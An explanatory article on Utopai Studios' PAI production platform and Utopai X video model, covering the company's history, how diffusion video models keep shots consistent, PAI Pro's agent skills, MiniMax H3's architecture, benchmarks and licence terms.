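# Utopai Studios' PAI production platform and Utopai X video model

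## The company and the technology before PAI (2022 to February 2026)

On 30 September 2026, Utopai Studios, a film and television studio in Mountain View, California, introduced a new version of PAI, its software for running AI-assisted productions, and Utopai X, the video model inside it. According to TV Tech's *Utopai Studios Launches New PAI and Utopai X to Advance Production Intelligence* (2026), Utopai X ranked second on a leaderboard where people choose between clips without knowing which model made them, and the studio advertised it as the highest-ranked model there from a US company. Three days later, Mo's *AI 视频榜全球第二，藏着一家新影视公司的野心* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis, the testing company that runs the leaderboard, lists Utopai X as a further-trained version of MiniMax H3, a model from Shanghai.

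### From game scenery to film

Cecilia Shen and Jie Yang founded the company in 2022 under the name Cybever. They had met at X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects. According to Forbes, Shen grew up in Toronto, dropped out of Waterloo during the pandemic and worked on AI for the Royal Bank of Canada before moving to Google. Yang was head of research at X and managed Shen's manager. GamesBeat's *Cybever unveils AI-based 3D world creation platform* traces Shen's interest in generating 3D scenes with software to her first project at X, which involved detecting and simulating objects.

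Cybever started in games. When it officially launched in December 2023, it had ten employees and offered game developers detailed 3D models built from design images, as its *Bridging Creativity and Technology* describes. By September 2024, when it announced a public test version, the team had grown to more than 25 people and the product had expanded from single objects to whole landscapes. The software turned a user's sketch into a map and terrain, placed towns and forests, and filled the scene with ready-made 3D objects from marketplaces such as TurboSquid. Yang told GamesBeat that generating objects directly from text limited their quality, so the system mostly retrieved and arranged objects that human artists had already made.

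Film crews also use scenes like these to plan difficult sequences. In previsualisation, or "previs", the director tries out camera positions and movements in a rough 3D version of the scene before anyone shoots. Cybever's software could build such scenes quickly. The company then added a step in which a video model would turn the rough 3D shot into finished-looking footage. *The Future of AI-Powered Filmmaking*, an undated Utopai Studios post from the Cybever years, describes turning an uploaded script into a storyboard, the storyboard into an editable 3D scene, and the scene into video. The company promoted this method as a way to give filmmakers more control. It complained that every adjustment in a text-to-video tool meant starting over, and said that a filmmaker working from a 3D scene could move a prop or change the lighting without altering the rest. The post reports no tests of the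 video step, so it describes the design but is only weak evidence that it worked.

### A studio with two presold projects

Selling tools was a growing business. Forbes reported revenue of $750,000 in 2024 and an estimated $7.5 million through the first half of 2025. Shen still thought it was the wrong business. "If you're just providing tools to Hollywood, you become part of their crew," she told Charlie Fink for a Forbes article about the company's change of course, which Utopai Studios has reposted. In her view, the real value lies in owning the films, and a supplier does not capture it.

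On 26 August 2025, Cybever became Utopai Studios. The film producer Marco Weber, until then its acting chairman, joined Shen as co-chief executive, and Yang stayed on as chief technology officer. Barraclough described the first two productions in *Utopai Studios Launches With Historical Epic ‘Cortés’ and Sci-Fi Series Project ‘Space’*. *Cortés*, about the Spanish conquest of Mexico, was planned as two 100-minute films from a script that the Oscar-nominated writer Nicholas Kazan had been trying to get made for more than 30 years. Project "Space", later called *Space Nation*, was an eight-episode science-fiction series. Utopai formed a joint venture with the sales company K5 International to sell everything it made, and signed an agreement with Opsis, an established previsualization firm.

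A $110 million revenue figure drew the most notice. It appeared in the headline of Fink's article, which said that Utopai had "booked" roughly that sum worldwide for the two projects. World Screen's *AI Tech Startup Rebrands as Utopai Studios* reported the same day that both projects were presold.

In a pre-sale, a broadcaster or distributor buys the right to show a film in its territory before the film is made. The buyer typically pays a deposit on signing and the rest when the producer delivers a finished film that meets the contract, so a studio with $110 million of pre-sales may have received very little of that money. Producers value these contracts partly because banks will lend against them.

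Later accounts treat the same figure more cautiously. In May 2026 Forbes wrote that the two projects could together fetch up to an estimated $110 million, contingent on delivery, and estimated Utopai's total 2025 revenue at less than $50 million. TMTPost's *AI闯入好莱坞*, in October 2026, also called the sum potential. The figure was published before K5 was due to present the series at the MIPCOM television market in October 2025 and the films at the American Film Market in November. Some contracts existed by then (Fink mentions deals in Europe for the series), but the total probably combined signed sales with expected ones.

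Even if every buyer pays in full, Utopai should expect only part of the total. Weber left in January 2026 to start Ex Machina Studios and took *Space Nation* along. Utopai remained co-producer and technology provider, with a percentage of the profits. The two buyers that Forbes names, Globo in Brazil and ZDF Studios in Germany, bought their rights from Ex Machina.

In November 2025 the studio expanded into Korea by setting up Utopai East, a 50-50 venture with Stock Farm Road, an investment firm co-founded by Brian Koo, a grandson of LG's founder. Stock Farm Road brought capital and industry contacts, Utopai brought the technology and the production workflow, and the venture was to co-produce Korean films and series for audiences abroad. The size of the investment is uncertain. The partners' announcement described a "multibillion-dollar" venture, and an article that Utopai Studios has reposted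 attributes the phrase "multiple billions" to unnamed sources close to the deal, but TechCrunch's *LG founder’s grandson, production firm partner up to bring AI to filmmaking* noted that the partners had not disclosed the venture's finances. Shen also told TechCrunch that every model and dataset the studio used was fully licensed. The claim about models became more relevant than the one about data once the studio built on someone else's model.

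On 2 February 2026, Utopai East announced its first purchase, the whole of Alquimista Media, a Seoul production company with 15 series and films in development. Alquimista's founder, Hyun Park, had worked at Warner Bros. Korea and Studio Dragon, and one of the company's recent films, *Bedford Park*, had just won a jury award at Sundance. The parties did not disclose terms, according to Utopai Studios' *Utopai East Buys Alquimista Media, Korean Production House*, a copy of Deadline's report. Utopai has since absorbed Utopai East, as VideoAge International reported. The purchase gave the studio conventional scripts and experienced producers, neither of which depended on its AI working. Utopai Studios had stopped being a technology vendor little more than five months earlier, but in the same announcement it again described itself as a technology company, a "tech hub for video storytelling" that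 was building its own video generation model.

### How a video model makes a clip

*Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (Yue, Huang and colleagues, 2025) credits recent progress in video generation largely to diffusion and transformers, and many current models combine the two. Diffusion turns random noise into a picture in small steps. A transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, can process each piece of its input using information from all the others.

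Training begins with real clips. A helper network first compresses each clip into a smaller grid of numbers, call it $x$. The developers then blend in random noise $\varepsilon$. In one common recipe the blend is

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\varepsilon,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). The transformer receives the blend, the value of $t$ and a caption, and has to predict $\varepsilon - x$, the direction that leads from the clip towards the noise. To generate something new, the software goes the other way. It starts from pure noise, gets the network's estimate of that direction, takes a small step against it and repeats, often a few dozen times. Broad shapes and movements tend to settle first and fine texture last. A decoder then expands the finished grid into frames.

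The transformer handles the grid as patches, each covering a small area of the picture over a short stretch of time. If the helper network shrinks height and width eightfold and time fourfold, and each patch covers two by two cells of the resulting grid, five seconds of 1280 by 720 video at 24 frames a second becomes 80 × 45 × 30 = 108,000 patches. If every patch draws on every other, each layer of the network processes nearly 12 billion pairs at each step. These connections allow a ball that leaves the left of the frame to still be the same ball two seconds later. They also keep clips short, because doubling the length quadruples the number of pairs. The early models in the survey by Yue and colleagues produced clips of two to five seconds, while MiniMax H3 makes segments of 4 to 15 seconds.

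A text prompt steers the process because the network learned from captioned clips. Another network turns the words into numbers, which the video network uses as it cleans up the patches. To strengthen the prompt's effect, the software commonly computes each step with and without it, then exaggerates the difference. A reference image, such as an actor's face, is compressed in the same way as the video and placed beside the noisy patches, without noise, for the network to use. Sound can be generated in much the same way. Older systems made a silent clip and had a second model add audio afterwards. Newer ones start with noisy audio alongside the noisy video and clean up both in the same pass, so the picture and sound of a door closing are generated together.

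Training a video model from scratch takes an enormous amount of video and computing, so most developers who want their own start with someone else's trained model, called the base model. They then adjust it towards the results they prefer through post-training, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen clips, or on pairs of clips with people's judgements of which is better. This costs a fraction of the original training and can considerably change the look and other tendencies of the model's output, though its ability to depict moving water or turning faces still comes mostly from the base model. Post-training usually requires the base model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A model has open weights when its maker offers those numbers for download, but the licence may still restrict who can use the model and for what, and the maker may keep the training data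 private. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and López López, 2026), which an AI model wrote under their supervision, describes how open-weight releases, many of them Chinese, had made capabilities comparable to those of closed models freely available by early 2026. Its examples are mostly language models, but a small film company looking for a base model would have drawn the same conclusion about video models.

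### Why a feature is harder than a clip

A 100-minute film with five-second shots has 1,200 of them, in line with the "hundreds or even thousands" that Mo gives for long-form work. Details must stay consistent across these shots: the lead actor needs the same face throughout, the kitchen window must stay on the same wall, and a glass that is half empty in the wide shot must also be half empty in the close-up.

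Nothing in the process above secures this. The patches of one clip draw on each other, but the next clip begins from fresh noise, and all that carries over is whatever the user supplies again. "A woman in a red coat" fits any number of women and a fair number of coats. Reference images narrow things down without settling them: a portrait from the front leaves the model to invent the back of the head, and it may invent a different one each time. World Labs' *Framing Worlds* lists the usual symptoms, settings that shift between takes and lighting that changes. (World Labs sells a 3D scene generator as the cure, so it has an interest in the diagnosis, but academic researchers work on the same fault. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CineScene*, set themselves the task of keeping one set constant from a handful of images while the subject and the camera move.)

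Small error rates add up over a feature film. Suppose a model gets the face, costume, place, light and props each right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, about one shot in ten has something wrong with it, or some 115 shots in the film. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a model can look nearly flawless in a demonstration reel and still leave a production with months of repairs.

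Revision makes this worse because directors rarely reject a shot outright. They may like the character but want softer light, or keep the room but want the actor to sit down sooner. A video model has no separate control for the light. Every patch draws on every other, so changing a few words of the prompt to adjust a lamp may also change the actor's expression. Even a change the director wants can affect later shots. As TMTPost points out, altering one shot raises the question of what to do with the thirty after it. Traditional computer animation largely avoids this because a character is a stored object that the software reuses in every shot.

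Cybever's 3D scenes were an attempt to get that stored object back. Utopai Studios argued in *Why 3D Layout Is the Missing Link in AI Video Generation* that footage built on a fixed 3D layout stays consistent across shots and camera angles, and it offered its research system 3DTown as proof. *Constructing a 3D Town from a Single Image* (2025) describes how the system cuts a top-down picture of a town into overlapping regions, uses an existing 3D object generator to build each one, and then fills in missing parts to join them into a coherent whole. This requires no new training. According to the company's post, 72% of human raters preferred the results to those of rival methods, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred their texture and structure 92% of the time.

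Those are respectable scores for 3D towns, but the raters were judging models of streets and buildings, and the company's claim was about video. In video, another network still has to generate the final image over the layout, and its output can drift. A layout also covers only part of what has to match. It can keep a street and its lamp posts in place for a whole film, but it doesn't record an actor's face, how muddy a coat was in the previous scene, or which take the director approved.

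## The first versions of PAI (March to August 2026)

Utopai Studios opened PAI to the public on 5 March 2026, after using it on its own film and television projects. Shabanov (2026) reported in *Utopai Studios opens access to PAI long-form AI video model* that this version could produce up to one minute of video, with up to 16 shots and 4K resolution. Users revised a sequence by typing the changes they wanted, and the company said PAI could then alter a performance, a movement or the composition without starting again. PAI also blocked requests for copyrighted characters and the likenesses of public figures, to keep filmmakers from accidentally infringing someone's rights.

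Utopai followed with two larger releases by June. The news reports on all three launches repeat the company's claims and include no tests, so this account of what PAI could do in these months comes largely from Utopai.

### From one minute to "virtually limitless"

The update of 15 April tripled the maximum video length to three minutes in 4K, which Utopai Studios called an industry first. It also improved the Story Agent, a language model that plans steps and uses other software to carry them out. The agent was meant to keep characters, settings and camerawork continuous from shot to shot. The other two headline features, multi-shot sequencing (generating several connected shots as one sequence) and multi-turn editing (refining a result through successive requests), were less new, since Shabanov had described versions of both in March. The company put a "next-generation model" at the core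 of the update but didn't explain what kind of model it was.

PAI 2.0, released on 2 June, changed how people used the software to an approach Utopai Studios described as "agent-first". Users tell the agent what they want to make and what material they already have, and the agent guides them from there. Easy Mode leads them step by step from story to storyboard, clips and finished timeline. Pro Mode opens Canvas, a workspace that shows the script, reference pictures, storyboard and clips together and lets users branch off alternative versions.

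For each 15-second segment, PAI 2.0 could also produce four keyframes in a two-by-two grid. A keyframe is a still picture that fixes how one moment should look, so a director can correct the staging before paying for any video. Users could then keep adding segments to a finished one, up to a length the company called "virtually limitless". PAI 1.0 stayed available until 2 July so that customers could finish their projects.

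Bolies, in *Utopai Studios Launches PAI 2.0 Generative Video Platform With Creative Agent*, wrote that PAI 2.0 produced 4K video natively, but other sources cast some doubt on this. Utopai also sells a version for programmers' tools, first called PAI Pro, and the price list in Utopai Studios' *PAI Code* includes only 480p, 720p and 1080p video for that version. SourcePulse's *pai-pro*, a summary of the project's code repository, lists 4K as a separate paid upscale from 1080p. Studios routinely use upscalers, which enlarge finished frames and fill in plausible detail. The web version of PAI may have worked differently, but three minutes of 4K video is much less impressive if an upscaler supplied most of the pixels.

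### Planning and memory

Utopai Studios' *Why We Built PAI as Production Infrastructure*, a post from the weeks before PAI 2.0, divides the software into four components. The Narrative Analysis Engine, which runs on the company's own language model, reads the script and drafts storyboards, character profiles and a visual style. The Dynamic Planning Core splits the project into tasks and puts them in order. The Persistent Memory Vault stores established characters, places and other assets so that later tasks can reuse them. The Adaptive Skills Framework picks an image or video model for each task and writes the prompt.

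The first three components prepare and store material, and the fourth passes it to a video model. This is a sensible design because every new clip begins from fresh noise, and PAI can resupply the right references each time without relying on the user to remember them. The obvious way to measure how well this worked would be to generate the same scene with the memory switched on and off and count the mismatched faces, but the post reports no such test.

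Utopai Studios' *Introducing PAI Pro* describes PAI Pro as a set of "skills", written instructions that teach a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code to do particular jobs. A filmmaker types a request at the command line, and the agent runs small programs that order images, clips and voices from Utopai's paid service. The skills are plain text, so outsiders can read how the system is supposed to behave. PAI Pro's memory is a project file on the user's computer that lists every script, picture and clip and links each to the items it came from. To make a new clip, the agent looks up the relevant items and attaches them to the request.

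### A three-minute scene in twelve segments

Suppose a director wants a three-minute scene. *script-compose*, PAI Pro's instructions for handling scripts, gives the video model's limit as 15 seconds, so for a scene of $T$ seconds the agent aims for

$$N = \lceil T/15 \rceil = \lceil 180/15 \rceil = 12$$

segments. It cuts at natural breaks, such as a change of location or the end of a speaker's turn, and copies the script word for word into a note for each segment. At the suggested pace of about 2.5 spoken words a second, a segment has room for some 37 words of dialogue and the whole scene for 450.

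The agent then prepares references. Under the image instructions, reproduced in awesomeskills.dev's *Utopai-Research/pai-pro*, each character gets a sheet with a close-up and full-length views from the front, side and back. The instructions call using a single front portrait "the single most-common mistake" because the character's identity then drifts from shot to shot. A character who gets soaked or injured needs another sheet for that state. Each location gets a still without people, and more stills if the light, weather or furnishings change.

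Segment 1 needs only these references and its part of the script. Each later segment also has to continue from the one before it, which makes eleven joins. *video-compose*, the instructions for video, attaches the whole previous clip to the request for new footage, which starts after the clip's last frame. Some other tools pass on only the last frame, as Remote OpenClaw's *Video Extend* describes for models such as Kling and Wan. A single frame shows where an actor's arm is but not whether it is rising or falling, so the full clip should make the join smoother.

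| What has to match | What PAI Pro can attach |
|---|---|
| Position and movement at the join | The previous clip |
| Face, build and clothes | The character sheet |
| Injuries, dirt, a change of costume | A separate sheet for that state |
| Layout and look of the place | The location still |
| Sound of a character's voice | A voice sample |
| Earlier events that have left no visible trace | Nothing, unless the prompt mentions them |

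A request to the video model can include up to nine images, three audio files and three videos, but the videos together can't exceed 15 seconds, the length of one full segment. If the agent includes all of segment 11 when it requests segment 12, it can't include any footage from segments 1 to 10. If a character hides a letter in a drawer in segment 3 and opens the drawer in segment 9, the letter will be there only if someone put it in the prompt or in a reference picture.

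Small errors can also build up from one join to the next. Say that each new segment makes an actor's hair slightly redder than in the clip it continues, by an amount $e$. Call the total shift in segment $k$ $d_k$, with $d_1 = 0$. If the previous clip is the only reference, then

$$d_k = d_{k-1} + e,$$

and by segment 12 the hair is off by $11e$. Now suppose the character sheet pulls each segment halfway back to the original colour before the new error comes in:

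$$d_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{k-1} + e.$$

The shift now levels off just below $2e$, however long the sequence gets. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why it helps to attach the same sheet every time. invideo's *AI Filmmaking*, a guide from another software vendor, recommends the same thing because small deviations can accumulate over a long chain. PAI Pro's instructions also include character references at each link. A sheet only corrects what it shows, so the colour of the daylight or the intensity of a performance can keep drifting if no reference shows it.

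The director could avoid the chain by generating all twelve segments separately from the sheets and stills. Errors would not pass from one segment to the next, but movement would no longer flow across the joins, so this suits scenes with a cut every 15 seconds or less. It would also be faster, because separate segments can run at the same time. Utopai Studios' *PAI-Pro*, the introduction to the code repository, gives three to six minutes for one clip, so a chain of twelve, which has to run in order, takes 36 to 72 minutes.

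Revising a segment in a chain can be expensive. At PAI Pro's price of $0.44 per second for 1080p video, each segment costs $6.60 and the scene costs $79.20, if every first take is usable. If the director later replaces segment 4, segment 5 still continues from the old version. The director can either hide the mismatch with a cut or regenerate everything from segment 4 onwards for another $59.40.

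Utopai Studios' *What Makes PAI Different From Other AI Filmmaking Tools* goes further, saying that PAI remembers earlier decisions and carries an update through to "every relevant frame". PAI Pro's instructions only have the agent update the notes for the affected segments when the script changes. It waits for the user to ask before ordering new clips because each one costs money. The links in the project file can at least show which clips came from the one that changed.

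Utopai's own instructions also fit poorly with the promise of nearly limitless length. A version of the script skill last updated on 9 June, a week after PAI 2.0 came out, tells the agent to raise the project's scope with the user if the script runs beyond about three minutes, according to Claude Marketplaces' *script compose* (2026). Users could keep adding segments, but the developers evidently expected the agent to discuss long projects with them first.

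### Early customers

When it announced PAI 2.0, the company said PAI had reached $11 million in annual recurring revenue. This is usually the current month's subscription income multiplied by twelve, so the figure implies roughly $917,000 a month, assuming customers keep paying, rather than $11 million already received. Bolies and TV Tech's *Utopai Studios Launches Pai 2.0, Cinematic Storytelling AI System* both attribute the number to the company, which didn't break it down by type of customer. Utopai also said PAI reached that figure less than two months after its "April debut", but the public had been able to use PAI since 5 March, so nearly three months is the fairer count.

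The largest named customer was Huace, a publicly listed Chinese film and television company. Under an agreement of 23 April, Huace made what Utopai Studios (2026) called a "massive annual usage commitment" to PAI, and the two companies agreed to share revenue based on usage. They published no amounts, and it's unclear whether the $11 million includes any of Huace's money. Huace's chairwoman, Zhao Yifang, said that her company had looked closely at the available models and chosen PAI for its long-form abilities and its fit with real production work. Her statement is the closest thing to an outside evaluation from these months, but Huace published no results and had a commercial interest in the deal. The two companies have since also partnered on an animated series.

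Other early uses were smaller. The basketball player James Harden made an animated short about his beard with PAI in April. The makers of *Chloe vs. History*, an online series that Utopai Studios says has more than 600,000 followers, disclosed that they had used PAI Pro, and the company opened the tool to everyone the following week. About a month after PAI Pro's GitHub repository appeared, SourcePulse counted 315 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, so some independent developers had noticed it, but not many. The licence may have put some off, since it allows personal and internal business use but requires a separate agreement for commercial use of the skills.

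### A model, or software around other models?

The company's description of PAI changed several times in these months. In February, Utopai Studios' *Opening the Next Chapter of Cinematic Storytelling* (2026) introduced it as "an AI model built for long-form video storytelling", which the studio had already been using internally. By the Huace announcement in April, the company was calling it "cinematic storytelling artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence normally means a system that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. A product for making films doesn't fit that definition, and the company offered no evidence of broader abilities.

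The infrastructure post then stated that PAI "was not designed to be another generation model", which is hard to reconcile with the February description. The company profile attached to the PAI 2.0 announcement still used the "general intelligence" label. The website now expands the name as Utopai Studios' *Production Assistive Intelligence*, and TV Tech described the September version as a "unified production system".

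The change matters because it is relevant to whose model generated the video. According to the infrastructure post, PAI sends tasks to both "first- and third-party foundation models", meaning Utopai's own and other companies'. Utopai did not name any of these models in the post, nor did it identify the video model in any of its launch announcements from February to June. PAI Pro's instructions mention only an "upstream model".

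PAI Pro's limit of nine images, three videos and three audio files matches the one Cloudflare's *Seedance 2.0* lists for a video model from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Software built on someone else's model often has the same limits as that model, so Seedance could plausibly be generating at least some of PAI Pro's video. But the match isn't conclusive, because another model could have the same limits and PAI could have used several models.

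In April, Utopai assured customers that it "does not train its models on copyrighted materials", but that assurance covers only the models Utopai trains. A studio that chose PAI partly for its clean data couldn't check the training data behind a third-party model without knowing which model had made its footage. MiniMax H3 was released on 31 July, almost two months after PAI 2.0, so it could only have been added to these versions later, if at all.

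## MiniMax H3, the model under Utopai X (July and August 2026)

MiniMax introduced H3 on 31 July 2026, at first as a service on its own servers, and offered the weights for download in early August. MiniMax, founded in Shanghai in 2021, had already built two generations of video models under the name Hailuo. H3 generates video and stereo sound together, in clips of 4 to 15 seconds at 24 frames a second. Utopai Studios later trained H3 further to make Utopai X, so much of what Utopai X can do and some of the legal questions about it come from H3.

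### How H3 makes a clip

In its model card, the technical description that accompanies the download, MiniMax divides H3 into three modules. H3-Context-IR rewrites the user's request in a detailed standard form. H3-Base turns the rewritten request into video and sound at 768p (768 pixels on the shorter side). H3-Regenerate-2K then produces a sharper version. MiniMax released only H3-Base.

H3-Base first turns all its inputs into numbers. Text goes through Qwen3-VL-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba that processes both text and images. H3 uses the numbers from Qwen's 50th layer, which represent the content of the prompt, rather than the reply Qwen would write. Reference images and videos go through both Qwen, which captures what they show, and a separate compression network, which preserves what they look like. Sound goes through its own compression network.

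The video network shrinks height and width sixteenfold and time fourfold, and the transformer takes the result in patches of two by two cells. A 15-second clip at 1344 by 768 pixels has 360 frames, so it becomes

$$\frac{1344}{32}\times\frac{768}{32}\times\frac{360}{4} = 42\times 24\times 90 = 90{,}720$$

patches. If the network shrank height and width only eightfold, there would be four times as many patches and sixteen times as many pairs for the transformer to process. This saving helps explain how H3 reaches 15 seconds. Sound adds very little, at most 1,200 items for 15 seconds of stereo. Reference videos cost much more, because H3 processes them alongside the new clip. A 15-second reference at the same size would quadruple the pairs.

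The transformer has 33 billion parameters. It processes words, pictures and sound in one sequence and predicts the video and audio together. About 13 billion of the parameters are in branches that adjust the network to the amount of noise left and the type of material. Software can calculate the branches' results once and store them, so these parameters don't have to be in memory to generate clips, though they are needed to train the model further.

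The standard settings also devote a lot of the work to the earliest stage. In vLLM's *MiniMaxAI/MiniMax-H3*, a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, a full-quality clip takes 49 passes through the transformer. If $u$ falls evenly from 1 to 0 over those passes, a common formula with H3's default setting of 12 gives the noise level as

$$t = \frac{12u}{1+11u}.$$

Halfway through, $u$ is 0.5 and $t$ is still about 0.92. The noise level stays above 0.97 for the first 14 passes, so more than a quarter of H3's passes run on nearly pure noise, while the broad layout is still settling.

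MiniMax released two versions of the transformer for different inputs. FL2VA takes text alone, or text with a first frame, a last frame or both. Ref2VA takes up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, with a limit of 12 files in total. Each video or audio clip must last 2 to 15 seconds, and the clips of each type can total at most 15 seconds. Audio must be submitted with at least one image or video. A filmmaker could use FL2VA to fill in the movement between two approved stills, and Ref2VA to keep a character's face and voice the same across shots. Seedance 2.0 and PAI Pro accept the same numbers of images, videos and audio files, so these limits are poor evidence of which model PAI used before September.

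Ref2VA can combine its references quite freely because of how MiniMax trained H3. Earlier developers often built separate models for animating a picture, copying a movement or editing a clip. MiniMax mixed these tasks from early in training and described each one in ordinary language. In an example from MiniMax's launch post, the user asks for a video that combines the camera movement of another video, the character in an image and the singing in an audio file. MiniMax also trained H3 on sequences with several shots, so one clip can contain a cut.

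### What someone building on H3 has to add

The first missing piece is H3-Context-IR, which rewrites a user's one-line request into the kind of long caption MiniMax used to train H3. Those captions average about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and MiniMax's own models wrote them after a much longer analysis of each item. For a ten-second scene on a starship, the rewritten request specifies the captain's hair and uniform, puts a cut at exactly 4.5 seconds, and describes the background noise and the music separately. For an edit, it lists every reference and notes whether H3 should preserve it, copy part of it or use it only as a guide.

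MiniMax calls this module critical to the quality of the output. It did not release the module, which depends on several other hosted models, but it published instructions for writing prompts in the same format, which a developer can give to a language model. Utopai Studios was better placed than most to do this, since PAI's agent already read scripts, chose references and wrote prompts. Captioning any new training footage in the same format would probably help too, since H3 would otherwise have to learn a new prompt format along with the new material.

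The download also lacks H3-Regenerate-2K, the module that raises 768p clips to 2K, which MiniMax has promised to release when it is ready. An ordinary upscaler has to estimate details such as small lettering or the pattern of a fabric. H3-Regenerate-2K instead gives the model the 768p clip and the original references, and the model generates the clip again at the higher resolution. At 2560 by 1440 pixels, a 15-second clip has 324,000 patches and nearly 13 times as many pairs of patches as at 768p, before counting any references. Comfy, which makes ComfyUI, a program widely used to run such models at home, advertised "2K video" on a cheap graphics card, but The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI* gives 768p as the limit for H3 in ComfyUI. A studio that needs a higher resolution has to add its own upscaler or pay for MiniMax's service.

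The first release also lacked sparse attention, in which each patch draws on a selection of the others. MiniMax had trained H3 to use it but included only the slower full attention. The published weights are distilled, meaning that MiniMax trained H3 to strengthen the prompt's effect with one calculation per step instead of the usual two. This reduces the computation needed to generate video, but further training can disrupt the distilled behaviour, so a developer planning extensive changes would usually prefer the undistilled weights. MiniMax supplies those only under its most expensive type of commercial licence.

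Other developers soon filled some of the gaps. FastH3, a family of post-trained versions of H3, generates a clip in four or eight steps. On eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips, the four-step version made a 15-second clip at 768p in 10.8 seconds with FastH3's own form of sparse attention and 14.2 seconds without it. LightX2V Turbo needs a similarly low number of steps and uses small add-on files that leave H3's original weights unchanged. These projects aim for speed, while Utopai wanted results that people prefer, but they show that outsiders could change H3 substantially with what MiniMax had published.

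A developer could avoid much of this work by running H3-Base itself and calling MiniMax's servers for the other two modules. A film studio that did this would be sending MiniMax prompts and footage from unreleased work. According to Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License*, MiniMax's terms for the hosted service let the company use customers' inputs and results to improve its products.

### How good H3 is

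When MiniMax released the weights, Artificial Analysis ranked H3 first in video editing, second in making video from text and third in making it from an image. The Decoder reported that H3 was the first open model to lead a video ranking. On 4 August H3 had 1,130 points for editing video with sound, 93 more than the runner-up. Artificial Analysis computes these Elo scores from people's votes between pairs of clips. On the usual scale, a 93-point lead means that voters should prefer H3's edit to the runner-up's about 63% of the time. Scores from the first days of voting can still change a lot, and MiniMax probably entered its full hosted system, so the released weights may do worse on their own.

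*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether video models can carry out a task step by step without breaking its rules. It has 27 tasks, such as getting through a maze or untying a knot, with 810 versions in total across three levels of difficulty. Each model receives a starting picture and a prompt and has to generate a video of the task being completed. The researchers kept a task only if at least one model solved a sample of it and at least one failed, and they ran half of the 810 versions to save money.

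Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated the task in each video as complete, partly complete or failed, and checked the video against a list of rules. Each item on the list scores $1/(x+1)$, where $x$ is the number of violations, and the rule score is the average across items. A video that breaks one of four rules once therefore gets a rule score of $(1+1+1+\tfrac{1}{2})/4 = 0.875$. The final score is the task score multiplied by the rule score, so a nearly motionless video that breaks no rules still gets little or nothing.

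| Type of task | MiniMax H3 | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Wan 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging and selecting objects | 41.6 | 60.8 | 52.9 | 21.4 |
| Changes over time | 40.3 | 45.3 | 36.5 | 30.2 |
| Puzzles with explicit rules | 50.6 | 44.6 | 37.5 | 10.4 |
| Handling physical objects | 44.4 | 56.0 | 52.5 | 24.4 |
| Overall | 44.4 | 51.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 |

H3 came second of nine models. Its lead over Kling 3.0 is too small to mean much, but it scored more than twice as high as either of the other two open models, Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5. It also outscored five of the six commercial models in He and colleagues' table, so their claim that commercial models consistently beat open ones doesn't hold for H3.

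The puzzle score is H3's best result but probably its least useful one for film. Object handling matters more because actors pour drinks and open letters, and H3's score on those tasks fell from 58.6 on the easy versions to 33.0 on the hard ones. The researchers also found that the later steps of generation mostly refine the early output and rarely correct it. If the actor reaches for the wrong glass in the first rough version of a shot, the director will usually have to generate the shot again.

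MiniMax said H3's 2K video cost less than a third of what mainstream competitors charged, but the comparison depends on the seller. In August, Atlas Cloud charged more for H3 ($0.14 per second) than for Seedance 2.0 ($0.112). Both prices are well below PAI Pro's for 1080p video. At $0.14 per second, the three-minute scene in twelve segments would cost $25.20 instead of $79.20.

### The licence

MiniMax's *New Releases* calls H3 "open source", which normally means anyone may use the software for any purpose, but H3's licence is much more restrictive. Atlas Cloud reviewed the licence clause by clause as it stood on 5 August. Atlas Cloud sells access to the hosted H3, so it has an interest in making the download look troublesome, but it quotes the main clauses directly.

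The licence applies everywhere except the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. People in those places need a separate licence from MiniMax. Clause V.4 also forbids users to "distribute, or display" the model or its outputs outside the permitted territory. A company in Singapore could lawfully generate a single shot with H3, but it would need further permission to show a film containing that shot in American cinemas.

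In the permitted countries, commercial use is free until the user's products and services bring in more than $20 million a year. Above that, the user needs written authorisation from MiniMax. A commercial product or service that uses H3 must also display the model's name prominently in its user interface. Atlas Cloud thinks this applies to the app or website, not to each film made with it, but acknowledges that this is its own reading.

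Developers may train H3 further and own the modified model, but the territorial limits and the duty to display the name still apply. They must also bind their own users to the licence's restrictions, run safeguards against abuse, provide a way to report it and suspend repeat offenders. The licence also forbids using H3 or its outputs to improve any other AI model, so a studio can adapt H3 to its own footage but can't use clips generated with H3 to train a separate model.

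MiniMax claims no rights in the videos people make and accepts no responsibility for them. If a rights holder sues over a video, the user has to defend MiniMax as well as itself. MiniMax does promise, under certain conditions, to defend customers of its own hosted service against patent and copyright claims, but not against claims about trademarks or a person's likeness.

Companies in the excluded places could apply for a licence from the start. In its *Q&A About License*, MiniMax says it grants one after reviewing the applicant's safeguards. In the discussion below, however, a MiniMax representative told a developer that applying "will auto get access", which suggests there is little review. In late August Comfy became the only official reseller of commercial H3 licences and began selling them worldwide. According to Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026), they cover further training,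 client work and full commercial rights to the outputs, and the top tier includes the undistilled weights. Customers may not resell the model or offer generation with it as a service. Comfy also tells customers that any commercial use on their own hardware requires a paid licence, which is stricter than the August text for small companies in permitted countries. It's unclear whether MiniMax had changed the terms or Comfy was simplifying them.

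### The Hollywood lawsuit and the excluded territories

MiniMax says it excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea because their rules on AI-generated video, copyright and people's likenesses are still changing. It attributes the US exclusion to its "ongoing generative video copyright litigation with major Hollywood studios". It calls the restrictions temporary but has set no date for lifting them.

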